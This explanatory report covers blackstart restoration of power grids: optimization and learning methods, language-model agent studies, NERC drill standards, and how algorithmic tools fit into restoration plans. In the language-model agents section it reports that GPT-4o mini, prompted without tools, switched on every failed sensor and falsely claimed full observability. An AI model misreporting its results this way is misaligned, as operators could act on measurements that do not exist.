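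The test of the method used a modified version of a standard nine-bus grid, with one blackstart unit, two other generators and load blocks of 3 to 16 megawatts. Simulated operators acted every two minutes. With no frequency limit, the fastest plan made frequency fall by more than 3 hertz, which would have tripped protective relays. Under the 5 percent rule, it still fell by as much as 2 hertz. The new method kept the fall within its 1 hertz limit, and a more detailed simulation of the same plan gave consistent results.

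That plan took 94 minutes. Adding a 10-megawatt battery cut this to 50 minutes because the battery could supply power as soon as load was picked up, while the generators were still responding. With the battery, some frequency dips slightly exceeded 1 hertz because of an approximation in the battery calculation. Physical trials in Britain also support using batteries this way. ISON's *System Restoration and Black Start* (2025), a summary of a meeting of grid operators, reports that batteries could pick up load blocks more than five times as large as conventional generators of the same capacity could.

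The 1 hertz limit is too loose for many real grids. A drop from 60 hertz to 59 would go below both the first Texas relay setting, 59.3 hertz, and the bottom of PJM's restoration range, 59.75 hertz. Staying above PJM's minimum would require a limit of 0.25 hertz, which would halve every pickup under the simplified formula. Some feeders would then be too large to reconnect until more generators were online, so the plan would take longer than 94 minutes.

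The nine-bus test is good evidence that the 5 percent rule can fail, but a grid with three generators can't show how often the rule fails in practice or whether the program would run fast enough on a system with thousands of buses.

### Tools for planners and control rooms

Computing time also limited earlier methods. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Advanced Techniques of Power System Restoration and Practical Applications in Transmission Grids* that several utilities had proposed dynamic programming, which builds a long plan from the best solutions to its shorter parts, but the number of possible grid states made it impractical for large systems and real-time use. The researchers used approximations and a smaller set of candidate solutions to plan the restoration of a 118-bus test grid.

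The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, developed two tools mainly for planners. Its Optimal Blackstart Capability software finds an order for starting power plants and suggests where to put new blackstart units. Its System Restoration Navigator finds cranking paths to chosen plants and critical loads, including alternatives when a line or generator is unavailable. EPRI's *Utility-Specific Blackstart and Restoration Strategies and Evaluation*, a 2021 project notice, offered utilities a study of two islands or zones with these tools for $125,000. This was a service for improving written plans, since EPRI expected each project to take 8 to 12 months.

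In *Online Decision Support Framework for Power System Restoration*, Cordova, Hooshyar and colleagues (2021) tested the Navigator on a 39-bus grid. It produced a 12-step sequence from a blackstart unit to another generator, picking up a non-critical load along the way. The Navigator calculates steady conditions after each switching disturbance has died away, so EPRI's researchers ran the sequence through another simulator that also covers the first fractions of a second. When they energized one 345-kilovolt line, the voltage at its far end briefly rose above 400 kilovolts. Starting a motor at the second power plant then disturbed the blackstart unit's voltage for about seven seconds. A path that passes the Navigator's checks can therefore still trip a relay when someone closes the breaker.

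Cordova and colleagues wanted to use the two programs together during a real blackout, but staff would still have had to enter the outage by hand. Neither they nor EPRI's project notice named a grid operator that had used the Navigator to run an actual restoration. Dominion Energy, a Virginia-based utility, has evaluated both EPRI tools for building new restoration paths as older power plants retire. The conference program *Wind & Solar Track* describes a planning study that used EPRI's tools for restoration with an offshore wind farm.

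Great Britain, which is outside NERC's system, has gone further toward using such a tool in a control room. From 31 December 2026, its grid operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), must be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework* (2024) gives a modeled average of 33.7 hours to reach 60 percent of national demand.

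NESO's Restoration Decision Support Tool combines live measurements, demand forecasts and existing restoration plans. NESO describes it as deterministic, so the same data should always produce the same recommendation. Its first phase helps engineers see the state of the network and compare it with the written plans, and later phases are to recommend routes. NESO planned to put the first version into service in the third quarter of its 2026–27 financial year, and the second more than a year later. It warned that delays to the control system the tool runs on could push the first version past the regulatory deadline. Ding (2025), in *DELIVER*, described a study of whether National Grid, which owns transmission lines in England and Wales, could support restoration decisions with a digital twin, a computer model kept up to date with the real grid.

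Faster switching and better knowledge of the load can also save a lot of time, even if the route stays the same. NESO assumes 25 minutes between reconnecting one block of customers and the next, and calculated that cutting this to 10 minutes would shorten the average time to reach 60 percent by about a third. In its model, the first block also has a 5 percent chance of tripping an island, and cutting that risk to 1 percent would save about 24 percent.

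### Reinforcement learning on local networks

In reinforcement learning for restoration, the state is the information the software has about the grid, such as which lines are live, which customers have power and which equipment has failed. An action switches on one element, and the reward is usually the amount of load restored, with more weight on critical customers.

One common method, the deep Q-network, trains a neural network to estimate the long-term value Q of taking action a in state s. Training moves the estimate toward

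r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ possible there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Closing a line that serves nobody can therefore have a high value if it leads to a hospital two steps later.

Most combinations of switch positions are useless or impossible, so designers often mask invalid actions, which limits the software to actions that the present state allows. A mask might exclude connecting a load that has no live path to a source. Checking whether an allowed action would pull the voltage too low still requires a power flow calculation.

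Most of this learning work concerns local distribution networks. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for restarting such networks from solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, without waiting for the transmission grid. This could give a town some power sooner, but it is a different task from transmission blackstart. Zou and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning work they reviewed restored local load without the explicit frequency limits that a transmission blackstart needs. Good results on a local feeder are therefore weak evidence that the same policy could safely start a second power plant from a 100-megawatt blackstart unit.

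In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, Chowdhury and Li (2026) trained two reinforcement learning methods as baselines for a system built on a language model. In their simulations, each action serves a load, repairs a line, closes a tie switch to a neighboring section, or starts a local generator. After each action, a full power flow calculation checks that voltages stay within 5 percent of normal and that no line is overloaded. If the check fails, the simulator cancels the action and applies a penalty.

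The two learned policies did poorly. On a 69-bus feeder, the deep Q-network restored less priority-weighted load with 15 actions (a score of 2.07) than with 10 (2.24). Extra actions should make it possible to restore at least as much, which suggests the policy was badly trained. The training set contained 200 simulated outages, and a larger one might have helped.

### Language-model agents

Chowdhury and Li's system combines a conventional program with GPT-5.4, a large language model from OpenAI. The program first lists the valid actions and shortlists the most promising. One GPT-5.4 agent then proposes four to six plans of three to six actions each, and the program simulates them. A second agent picks a plan, and a third explains the choice. The system carries out only the plan's first action, then starts again from the new state.

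The researchers tested all methods on the same 25 outages for each network. These are the results for the largest one, with 118 buses:

| Method | Priority-weighted load, 10 actions | Priority-weighted load, 15 actions | Critical load, 10 actions | Critical load, 15 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several GPT-5.4 agents | 3.23 | 4.63 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tree search | 2.47 | 4.47 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Actor–critic (learned) | 2.18 | 3.48 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
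| Single GPT-5.4 agent | 2.26 | 3.32 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Deep Q-network (learned) | 1.98 | 3.21 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Tree search simulates many sequences and chooses the most promising next action, without training or a language model. It beat the single GPT-5.4 agent on weighted load in all six comparisons across the three networks. The group of agents beat tree search in all six, but by only 3 to 7 percent in five of them. Chowdhury and Li didn't report how much results varied among outages, so it is hard to know how reliable the smaller gaps are. They also didn't compare the agents with an exact optimizer such as a MILP solver, which would have shown how much room for improvement remained.

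The language model receives only the shortlist, so the rule that produces it limits what the model can recommend. The program scores each action with weights of 0.40 on the priority-weighted load it restores, 0.25 on the load it makes reachable, and 0.35 on whether it serves a critical customer. A line repair that would allow a hospital to be restored three steps later could score too low to reach the agents. If an operator disagrees with a recommendation, the cause may be these weights rather than the model's explanation.

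A run took between 9 and 48 minutes, or roughly one to three minutes per action if the system used all its allowed actions. That is fast enough when operators wait ten minutes or more between load pickups, but too slow when frequency is already falling.

In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs*, Arka, Sakib and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a narrower job. Their system plans the order in which crews repair phasor measurement units, sensors that take synchronized voltage and current readings. Each sensor lets operators observe its own bus and every neighboring one. A MILP solver chooses the repairs that make the most buses observable with the crews available. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, calls the solver and explains its plan, and a person approves or changes each step.

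On a 57-bus grid with 70 percent of the sensors out, the system took as many steps as the same tools did without the language model. With 90 percent out, it took 7.76 percent more steps on average, and about 22 percent of runs didn't finish. Some of those runs had too few crews, and in others the model stopped early or reached its output limit. The language model did not improve the plans, so its value must come from its explanations and its answers to operators' questions.

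The solver was essential. When Arka and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for a plan in a single prompt without any tools, it switched on every failed sensor at once and reported that the whole grid was observable. An operator who believed this could act on measurements that didn't exist.

In all eight steps that the researchers checked, the model's explanations contained the same reasons as a human-written reference and no invented sensors or figures. But the human wrote those references from the same solver output, so the check couldn't show whether an explanation would help an operator notice that the solver had bad data, which is the more important use in a blackout.

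Much stronger models were available when both papers appeared. A current model might avoid the unfinished runs, but a MILP solver would still be better for the calculation itself, because it can prove how close its answer is to the best one the constraints allow.

### Missing data, failed starts and unfamiliar events

Each of these programs needs to know which parts of the grid are live before it can choose the next step, and a blackout can cut off that information, as happened in much of Ontario in 2003. FERC and NERC (2017) studied how companies would restore the grid without SCADA, the system for remote measurement and control, or the energy management software that depends on it. An optimizer could still work from telephone reports, but someone would have to enter them and decide which to trust. Arka and colleagues' tool restores lost measurements, but it assumes that operators know which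 lines are connected.

Errors in load size may be even more dangerous than errors about the network. Zou and colleagues give each load block a fixed size, but Shi and colleagues note that cold load pickup can increase a block's demand for minutes to hours. Under the simplified formula, the frequency dip grows with the square of the load picked up. A block that returns at two and a half times its expected size would therefore turn a predicted dip of 0.2 hertz into one of 1.25 hertz. NESO admits that it has no reliable understanding of demand just after a national blackout. A planner can protect the island by assuming the highest plausible demand for each block, though this slows restoration.

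The optimization models also assume that equipment starts. Zou and colleagues fix the cranking time of each generator in advance. *A Black Start Strategy for Hydrogen-integrated Renewable Grids with Energy Storage Systems* (2025) requires every self-starting generator to start at the second time step. Spain and Portugal had failed blackstart attempts in 2025, so the possibility of a failed start is a serious omission.

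If a generator fails, staff can mark it as unavailable and solve the problem again, but they may already have lost an hour following the first plan. Suppose an operator can send starting power to only one of two plants. Plant C would supply 300 megawatts but starts on 70 percent of attempts, while plant D would supply 240 and starts on 95 percent. A program that assumes every start succeeds would choose C. Allowing for failures, C supplies 210 megawatts on average and D supplies 228, so D is better even before counting the time lost to a failed start. This comparison requires accurate start records, and a plant that has never attempted a real blackstart may have few.

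Optimization handles unfamiliar patterns of damage better than learned policies do. *Optimal Electric Grid Black Start Restoration Subject to Threats* (Stamber, Arguello et al., 2022) explains that a blackstart plan has to fit the constraints imposed by the particular disruption. A user can remove ten damaged lines from a MILP without retraining anything, whereas a learned policy may never have been trained on that combination. Chowdhury and Li varied the outages and loads in their tests but kept each network's basic layout, and they don't claim that their system would work on an arbitrary new layout.

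Neither approach can account for a fact that its model doesn't represent. When a refinery evacuation blocked Detroit Edison's restoration routes in 2003, an optimizer would have needed someone to translate the news into a list of unusable substations. A language model might help most here, by turning crew reports into proposed changes to the solver's data for an operator to confirm. Neither of the 2026 language-model studies tested this use. A realistic test would replay the record of a past blackout, including its wrong and missing reports, and give the software only what the control room operators knew at each moment.

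## Restoration drills and what they test

NERC's two restoration standards require companies to train their operators, take part in drills, and test both their plans and their blackstart resources.

### What the standards require

| Duty | Who must do it | How often | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a restoration drill, exercise or simulation | Reliability coordinator | Twice a calendar year | EOP-006-3 R8 |
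| Invite every transmission operator and generator operator that the plans identify | Reliability coordinator | At least once every two calendar years | EOP-006-3 R8.1 |
| Take part when the coordinator asks | Transmission operators and generator operators | Each time | EOP-005-3 R10 and R16 |
| Train System Operators in restoration | Reliability coordinator and transmission operators | Every year | EOP-006-3 R7, EOP-005-3 R8 |
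| Train field crews with unusual switching tasks | Transmission operators, and the transmission owners and distribution providers named in their plans | Two hours every two calendar years | EOP-005-3 R9 |
| Train the staff who start blackstart units | Generator operators | Two hours every two calendar years | EOP-005-3 R15 |
| Verify that the plan would work | Transmission operators | At least every five years | EOP-005-3 R6 |
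| Test each blackstart resource | Generator operators, to rules the transmission operator sets | At least every three calendar years | EOP-005-3 R7 and R14 |

NERC lets the coordinator choose the form of each drill, from a tabletop discussion to a two-day simulation. To prove compliance, the coordinator needs dated documents showing that it held two drills and invited the right companies. NERC sets no pass mark, so a drill would still count if every simulated island collapsed. Operators might learn more from such a drill than from one that went smoothly.

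A transmission operator that receives only the minimum number of invitations would take part in five regional drills in ten years, and a person who works rotating shifts might attend fewer. The annual training partly makes up for this. NERC requires the training for a transmission operator's staff to cover the plan, restoration priorities, cranking paths, synchronizing, and the return of balancing duties to the balancing authority.

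### Tabletop exercises, simulators and live tests

In a tabletop exercise, operators talk through a blackout and explain what they would do. They have plenty of time to question the plan, but they can't see whether a step would work. If someone proposes reconnecting 80 megawatts of customers to an island that can safely take 15, the mistake goes undetected unless a colleague catches it.

An operator training simulator combines control room software with a computer model of the grid. Operators open and close simulated breakers, and the model calculates the effect on voltage and frequency. The same 80-megawatt mistake would pull down the simulated frequency and might collapse the island. Working with NERC, FERC (2016) reviewed the restoration plans of nine organizations and found that most used such simulators in their drills. A simulator can reproduce only the problems that someone has built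 into the model or adds during the drill.

In a live test, EOP-005-3 requires at least that a blackstart unit start without outside power and energize a bus. If energizing a bus isn't possible during the test, staff may instead confirm that the unit can do so, for example by checking the breaker's controls. The unit does not have to start another power plant, although that is its main purpose in a restoration.

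Some of the nine organizations went further by isolating a cranking path, energizing it from the blackstart unit, starting the motors at the next plant and connecting that plant's generator. FERC notes that some of these motors can reach 10,000 horsepower, so starting them is a much harder test than energizing a bus. Companies can run this test only where they can isolate the path without cutting off customers.

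Passing a test every three years is weak evidence that a unit will start in a blackout. A unit that starts on 80 percent of attempts, each independent of the others, would have a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of passing three tests in a row and so having a perfect record after nine years. With annual tests, which some of the nine required, that chance would be 13 percent (0.8⁹).

The companies also did not typically test their blackstart units in extreme temperatures, when they may need those units to meet high demand. During a cold spell in the Southwest in February 2011, ten blackstart resources were unavailable, accounting for 687 of the affected region's 1,150 megawatts of blackstart capacity.

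### PJM's drill of 13 and 14 May 2026

PJM (2026) described the plan for its spring drill in an information package for participating companies. The scenario was a large disturbance that had blacked out most of PJM's territory. Operators would work with the generators and lines available on the day, so a line out for maintenance would also be out of service in the drill.

PJM encouraged each transmission owner to propose two "injects" by 1 May. Injects are unexpected problems that organizers add to a drill, such as a damaged substation, a blocked cranking path or a dead substation battery. On 12 May, PJM tested the telephone and email systems.

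The drill was due to start at 8 a.m. the next day. Companies in blacked-out areas began restoring power from the bottom up and had an hour to report the condition of their systems. They then reported restored lines every ten lines or every 30 minutes, and generation at least hourly. PJM's usual four-hour target for getting power to nuclear plants applied. PJM's operators tracked progress on their own simulator, looked for ways to help, and dealt with neighboring grids.

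The first day ended at 2 p.m. with a debriefing, and work resumed the next morning. PJM aimed to restore every available 500- and 765-kilovolt line by 1 p.m. on the second day, if there was enough load and generation to support them. It also planned to take over frequency control and return to normal central operation when conditions allowed.

*2026 PJM Spring RTO Restoration Drill Summary* (Thomas, 2026) reports 255 participants on the first day and 244 on the second. Communication was good overall, and participants liked using alternate cranking paths. A few transmission owners had trouble with their simulators, and some plans needed minor updates. Participants rated their satisfaction with the drill 4.3 out of 5. Thomas does not report how long it took to get power to the nuclear plants, how much load operators restored or whether any island collapsed. Those results would be a better measure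 of the operators' performance than the satisfaction score.

### The joint reviews of restoration plans

FERC and NERC staff have reviewed restoration planning several times since 2014. These reviews were not compliance audits, and their recommendations are not binding.

For the 2016 review, staff read the nine organizations' plans, met with them and watched some of their drills. They found the plans mostly thorough and detailed. Companies that had a target time for restoring their systems set it between 7 and 16 hours, assuming that little went wrong, but most had taken longer in simulations.

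FERC recommended three changes to restoration planning and training, and suggested considering changes to the standards to bring them about:

- Companies should update their plans for any long-lasting change that affects them, even if it isn't permanent. A generator that is out of service for a long time is one example.
- They should verify a plan again after a significant change.
- They should train operators to hand control back to the balancing authority. Drills usually left this until late in the session, so operators might not get enough practice.

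Version 3 of EOP-005, which NERC's board adopted a year later, added the third item to the required training but left out the other two. A company can therefore redraw a cranking path, get its revised plan approved and wait up to five years to verify that the new path works. This is a poor result, because the reviewers had already seen companies voluntarily retest their plans after significant changes.

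The latest review, NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), focused on cold weather. It reported that more than 150 generating units designated for blackstart, with a capacity of about 19,000 megawatts, had outages during Winter Storm Elliott. The study team surveyed all 11 US reliability coordinators in those two interconnections, along with selected transmission and generating companies. About half the blackstart resources surveyed could run on a second fuel, but few of their owners reported testing a start on it. At least one unit had to start on natural gas before it could switch to its second fuel, so it could not start if the gas supply had already failed.

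The team also found that restoration plans lacked clear criteria for how long a blackstart unit can sit idle in freezing weather before it needs extra protection. If an operator waits too long to start a unit, it might no longer work. NERC's nine recommendations include tests on the second fuel, in extreme cold where practical, and simulator training on restoration in such weather.

PJM has considered alternating between spring and winter conditions in its drills while still holding the drills at the same time of year. In New York, NYSRC's *Worksheet for RRS Response to Black Start Study Recommendations* (draft, March 2026) is for identifying which existing rules cover each recommendation and what gaps remain.

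### Restoring the grid without SCADA

The 2016 review also led FERC and NERC to study restoration without SCADA or energy management software. Eight companies volunteered, and the study team reviewed their documents, visited each one and discussed several scenarios, ranging from partial loss of measurements to complete failure of the control room system.

All eight companies said they could still carry out their plans, but more slowly. Crews would travel to substations, operate the equipment by hand and phone the readings to the control room. Staff at power plants would report the frequency. In the control room, some companies would have an employee mark the state of the grid on a paper diagram with colored pins, and most would use a spreadsheet to calculate how much load each island could take next.

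| Subject | What the study found | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Operators would make many more calls, and satellite phones might lack capacity in a large emergency | Check that backup systems can handle the extra use, and practice with them |
| Staff | More people would have to work at substations, many of which lack food, water and toilets | Plan how to collect data and provide transport, food and shelter |
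| Backup power | Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but full restoration could take more than a day | Provide longer-lasting backup power at key sites |
| Analysis | Software that estimates the grid's condition and checks whether it could survive a failure would stop working | Prepare other tools, especially for the later stages |
| Training | Most companies had not practiced restoration without SCADA | Include the loss of SCADA in restoration training |

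The study found that all eight companies would still be able to restore their grids. But most had never practiced doing it this way, so the finding rests largely on their own assessment of their plans. The volunteer companies may also have been better prepared than average, since the team looked for competent companies with experience of extreme events.

Some obstacles are hard to foresee without practice. One company pointed out that a fuel supplier's trucks might be stuck behind garage doors that need electricity to open. During a real restoration in 2003, Ontario's operators lost remote control of many stations.

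The companies also said that without SCADA they might keep islands separate for longer, so that a mistake would black out a smaller area. An operator would have to weigh that protection against a slower recovery, with less information than usual about the islands.

### Do drills improve performance?

There is reasonable evidence that drills and tests improve written plans. FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), which drew on nine electricity and gas companies, found that those doing extra tests and training used what they learned to improve their plans. Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources* reports that, in an earlier joint study, expanded blackstart tests also helped utilities correct their plans and computer models.

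Operators also report learning from drills. PJM's *2025 Fall Restoration Drills* (2026) reports that newer operators learned to balance generation with load and that some companies realized their plans needed more detail. *2025 PJM Spring RTO Restoration Drill Summary* (Guignet, 2025) reports that participants found listening to discussions when conditions forced a departure from procedure to be one of the most useful parts of the drill. This suggests that drills can give people practice in judgment as well as in following steps.

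These findings don't show whether trained operators restore a grid faster or make fewer mistakes. They come mainly from the companies themselves, and a company that chooses to train more may also be better run in other ways. A coordinator could get better evidence by recording how long it took to get power to each nuclear plant, how many islands collapsed and how much load was restored each hour, then comparing these across drills of similar difficulty.

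Utilities do not always share what they learn from exercises. E&E News' *Grid attack exercise exposes threat-sharing issues* reports that only a quarter of the utilities in GridEx III, NERC's 2015 exercise on attacks against the grid, submitted the "lessons learned" reports NERC had requested.

### What drills seldom test

In a simulator, equipment usually works unless an organizer makes it fail. Real equipment can fail in ways nobody thought to include, as Duke Energy found in 2022 when its outage software failed despite passing simulated tests. Even a drill that includes a blackstart unit failing to start can't reveal that a particular unit has a frozen valve.

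PJM's drill also gave operators little experience of fatigue. They worked for six hours on the first day, had about 18 hours off and then worked five more. In a real blackout, the work could continue through the night. Field crews at most companies in the SCADA study work 12-hour shifts, which can stretch to 16 in an emergency. An overnight drill would show whether tired people miss more errors and whether one shift gives the next an accurate account of the grid. It would be expensive, but a coordinator could run one every few years with a small group.

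Drills seldom involve restoring several regions at once. EOP-006-3 requires each coordinator to hold its own drills but does not require neighboring coordinators to join them. Thomas's *2026 PJM Fall RTO Restoration Drill Dates* lists 13 sessions, ten of them for a single company. The American Public Power Association reported that PJM and New York's grid operator held a joint simulator drill one May on high demand rather than restoration.

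GridEx covers a much larger area. More than 370 organizations in the United States, Canada and Mexico took part in November 2025, according to Electric Energy Online (2025). Its scenario of cyber and physical attacks tested crisis response and recovery. Utility Dive reported that an earlier GridEx led NERC to warn of an "urgent need" to consider alternatives to operators' usual communications systems. This finding is useful, but it doesn't show that two coordinators could safely join their islands.

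No program of drills can cover every combination of failures. If a restoration depends on 20 lines, plants and substations, 190 pairs of them could fail together. At two drills a year, a coordinator would need 95 years to practice each pair once.

Success in a known scenario is weak evidence of how operators would handle an unfamiliar one. Practicing a planned cranking path helps them remember the steps, but in an unfamiliar blackout they must first recognize that the path won't work and then find another. Companies in PJM's drill knew beforehand that most of the region would be blacked out and that they would start with a bottom-up strategy. In a real blackout, they would have to determine the extent of the outage and choose a strategy themselves.

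PJM makes its drills less predictable by using injects and the day's actual outages. Organizers could also hide the starting conditions from operators and include some false breaker readings. In some drills, they could leave parts of the grid running, as happened in New York and Ontario in 2003. If a team restores power quickly in the familiar scenario but much more slowly in the altered one, the coordinator will know that its operators need more practice diagnosing the grid, not just carrying out the plan.

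## Placing algorithmic tools inside emergency and restoration plans

None of the three standards mentions optimization or machine learning, so a utility that wants to use such a tool has to work out where it fits in plans written for people. The tool could help planners write the plan, advise operators during an emergency, carry out steps an operator has ordered, or choose and carry out steps itself.

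| Job | Example | Fit with the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Help write the plan | EPRI's software for finding cranking paths | Good, because people review the result before anyone uses it |
| Advise the operator | NESO's restoration tool for Britain | Unclear if the tool produces sequences that are not in the plan |
| Carry out ordered steps | Duke Energy's outage rotation tool | Good, if staff can also do the work without it |
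| Choose and act | A learned controller that sheds load when voltage falls | Poor under the EOP standards, but other standards cover automatic schemes |

One product can do several of these jobs. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki) presents an alarm assistant from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. In a sample exchange, the assistant advises the operator by warning that an EEA 1 is possible and bringing up the EOP-011 procedure. It also asks whether to re-run a power flow calculation and whether to redispatch generation, and the operator answers yes or no. If a "yes" makes the software change the output of power plants, the assistant is also carrying out steps. A utility therefore needs to classify each function of a product separately.

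### Sequences computed in advance

EOP-005-3 does not specify how a planner must arrive at a restoration sequence, so a cranking path found by an optimizer needs the same approval and verification as one an engineer drew by hand. But the optimizer's output may not be enough for the verification. NERC explains that the dynamic simulations used for this should show how frequency and voltage respond as generation and load are added, and many optimizers leave out voltage.

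Planners can't prepare a sequence for every kind of damage. Suppose a company's cranking paths use 20 lines. A storm could disable one, two or three of them in 1,350 ways. An optimizer might produce a sequence for each, but the reliability coordinator would have to review 45 a day to finish within its 30-day limit. The company can write sequences for the most likely cases, but it needs either general strategies or a tool that works during the blackout for the rest.

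### Sequences generated during a blackout

A tool that ranks options already in the plan raises few problems, because an Operating Process lets operators choose among written options.

If the tool builds a new sequence from live data, it is harder to say what the coordinator has approved. The coordinator has to determine that the company's plan is compatible with other companies' plans, and it can't do that for a sequence nobody has seen. This weakens any argument by the company that the coordinator approved the tool along with the plan, and that anything the tool recommends is therefore part of the plan.

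The text of R1 also counts against that argument. Part 1.5 requires the plan to identify the cranking paths, so a plan that left the tool to find them would not comply. R2 requires the company to describe any changes in other organizations' roles and tasks before the plan takes effect, but a sequence computed during a restoration could give a power plant operator or a local utility a task it had not been told about.

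It would be better for the coordinator to approve a permitted range of sequences than to treat every new sequence as a departure from the plan, which would make the tool hard to use just when the written sequences had failed. The plan would list the paths the tool may combine, the limits on voltage, frequency and load pickup, and the priorities it must follow. Any sequence within that range would count as part of the plan.

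The same approach would help with the five-yearly check. The company can test whether the limits keep the grid safe across many kinds of damage, and whether the tool stays within them. Verifying a few of the tool's sequences would teach the company little about the others it might produce.

### Does retraining a model trigger R4?

R4 of EOP-005-3 ties new approval of a restoration plan to permanent changes in the physical grid. Retraining a model does not change any line or generator, so on a literal reading it does not trigger R4.

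Suppose a company retrains its tool in June, and the tool now recommends starting a large, slow plant before a small, fast one. This could change the first eight hours of a restoration more than a new transmission line would. The company could still use the new version without telling its coordinator. The annual plan submission might not reveal the change either, because the plan's wording could stay the same.

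The literal reading of R4 is stronger, even though it gives a poor result. NERC's rationale, like R4 itself, concerns modifications to the grid, and it exempts device and administrative changes that don't matter to the plan. A broader reading is arguable because, under the rationale, companies should resubmit the plan when a modification would substantively change their ability to carry it out or would affect the coordinator's ability to monitor and direct the restoration. A retrained model could do either.

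A company can fix this itself by naming the tool's version in its plan. Adopting a new version would then require changing the approved text, and R1 requires the company to have a plan its coordinator has approved.

R4 may require a company to revise its plan after a permanent change to the grid, but nothing in the standard requires it to update its algorithmic tool. A learned policy could therefore keep recommending a route through a line that no longer exists.

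### What R5 requires in the control rooms

R5 requires the plan to be in both control rooms, on paper or electronically, but does not mention software that the plan relies on. A company could have the right document in both rooms but the software in only one, or different versions of the software in each. If operators moved to the backup control room halfway through a restoration, they might get different advice from the same data.

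The tool's computers also need power and a network connection. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review of possible uses on the Texas grid, reports that NERC's cybersecurity standards limit ERCOT's use of cloud computing. Kroposki states that those standards do not currently allow any cloud service, and proposes a language model that could run on the company's premises, even on a laptop. That restriction suits restoration, since a tool that depended on a distant data center might be unreachable in a blackout.

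### Tools that operate breakers

Operators already open and close breakers through software, so a tool that carries out an order is nothing new under the standards.

EOP-011-4 requires manual load shedding fast enough for the emergency, and a utility may be able to meet this requirement only with its algorithmic tool. In the earlier example, a utility keeps 250 circuits off and switches to a different 250 every half hour, which requires 500 switching operations each time. If the tool fails and two operators can each make two switching operations a minute, one change takes 125 minutes. Customers who expected half-hour outages would be without power for two hours or more. The plan should therefore include a slower schedule for manual rotation as well as the tool's speed.

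A tool that chooses and acts by itself fits the EOP standards poorly. According to NERC, the team drafting EOP-011 in 2014 added "Operator-Controlled" before "manual Load shedding" in response to comments. NERC also defines a System Operator as an individual. An operator who decides how much load to shed and lets software pick the circuits arguably still controls the shedding, but the added wording is much harder to reconcile with software that decides when to shed load.

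NERC does not forbid automatic action. Separate standards cover underfrequency relays, for example, and require engineers to design the scheme beforehand. Another standard, PRC-012-2, covers schemes that detect predetermined conditions and automatically trip generation or load. It requires the reliability coordinator to review such a scheme before it goes into service and again before any functional change, which includes most changes to its logic. A company that wants a learned controller to shed load within seconds would do better to seek review under PRC-012-2 than to call it manual load shedding. Retraining the controller would then probably count as a change in logic, so PRC-012-2 handles retraining better than R4 does.

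### What NERC, ERCOT and government agencies advise

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC wrote that the operator "should have the final input". The white paper is advice, which auditors can't enforce, and the phrase doesn't specify how much judgment the operator must exercise. It covers an operator who compares three routes as well as one who presses "yes" forty times in a row.

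ERCOT suggests that large language models could recommend emergency actions such as load shedding, and lists restoration after blackouts among the industry's possible uses of reinforcement learning. Its own uses in 2025 were much more modest. It had tools that forecast how much charge batteries would hold and how much power large flexible customers would use, and it was developing one to find errors behind unusual market prices. Its table of potential in-house applications did not include restoration. ERCOT also described much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access, and said few of its staff were prepared to develop machine learning applications.

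CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) contains the most detailed advice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other American and allied agencies for companies that run physical infrastructure. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and setting thresholds at which a company returns to a non-AI system. They also say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, meaning decisions about physical harm to people or property. This advice would cover some restoration steps, such as energizing a line where a crew may be working.

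The uses of AI reported in 2026 were mostly far from emergency control. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities using AI to prioritize maintenance and forecast demand. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and MIT are working on machine learning for connecting new projects to the grid. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes federal funding for tools that would support operators in real time, a use closer to the advisory role.

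Record-keeping may be a bigger obstacle than accuracy. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what data an AI system had used, what it had done, or why. If an operator followed a tool's advice during a blackout and nobody saved the data behind it, investigators could not tell whether the tool was wrong or had received a false breaker reading.

### How much to automate

Speed is a good reason to automate some emergency actions. When a voltage collapse takes only a few seconds, nobody has time to approve a response. Operators can also receive more alarms than they can read. Kroposki gives a figure of 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and a tool that groups them could keep an operator from missing the one that matters.

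Speed is a much weaker reason to let software act alone in a restoration, because operators can spend two minutes checking the next step while they wait for a plant to start or a load pickup to settle.

Deterministic software is also more consistent than people. Language models usually lack this advantage because developers build some randomness into them, as CISA notes. Consistency also carries a risk, because six neighboring utilities that buy the same tool may all make the same mistake on the same night, which six different operators probably would not do.

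An optimizer can compare many restoration sequences, which is a strong reason for using it to recommend options. This doesn't show that the software should make the final choice, since an operator can review the best three of a thousand sequences.

Most operators have never restored a blacked-out grid, so the conditions are new to them as well as to an algorithmic tool. This weakens the assumption that people handle novel conditions better. Operators' advantage is that they can get information the tool's model lacks, such as news of a closed road, which is a reason to give them time to use it.

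Missing data hinders both operators and software, although operators can telephone a substation and software can estimate some of the missing values. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose using generative AI to estimate the state of the grid where measurements are sparse. Operators could mistake these estimates for measurements because the two look the same on a screen, so a tool used in restoration should show which values are estimated.

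As with load shedding, regulators should settle value choices beforehand where they can, such as whether to restore a town or a factory first. In cases they didn't foresee, it is better to leave the decision to a person who can explain it afterwards than to an algorithm using a weight that a programmer chose for another purpose.

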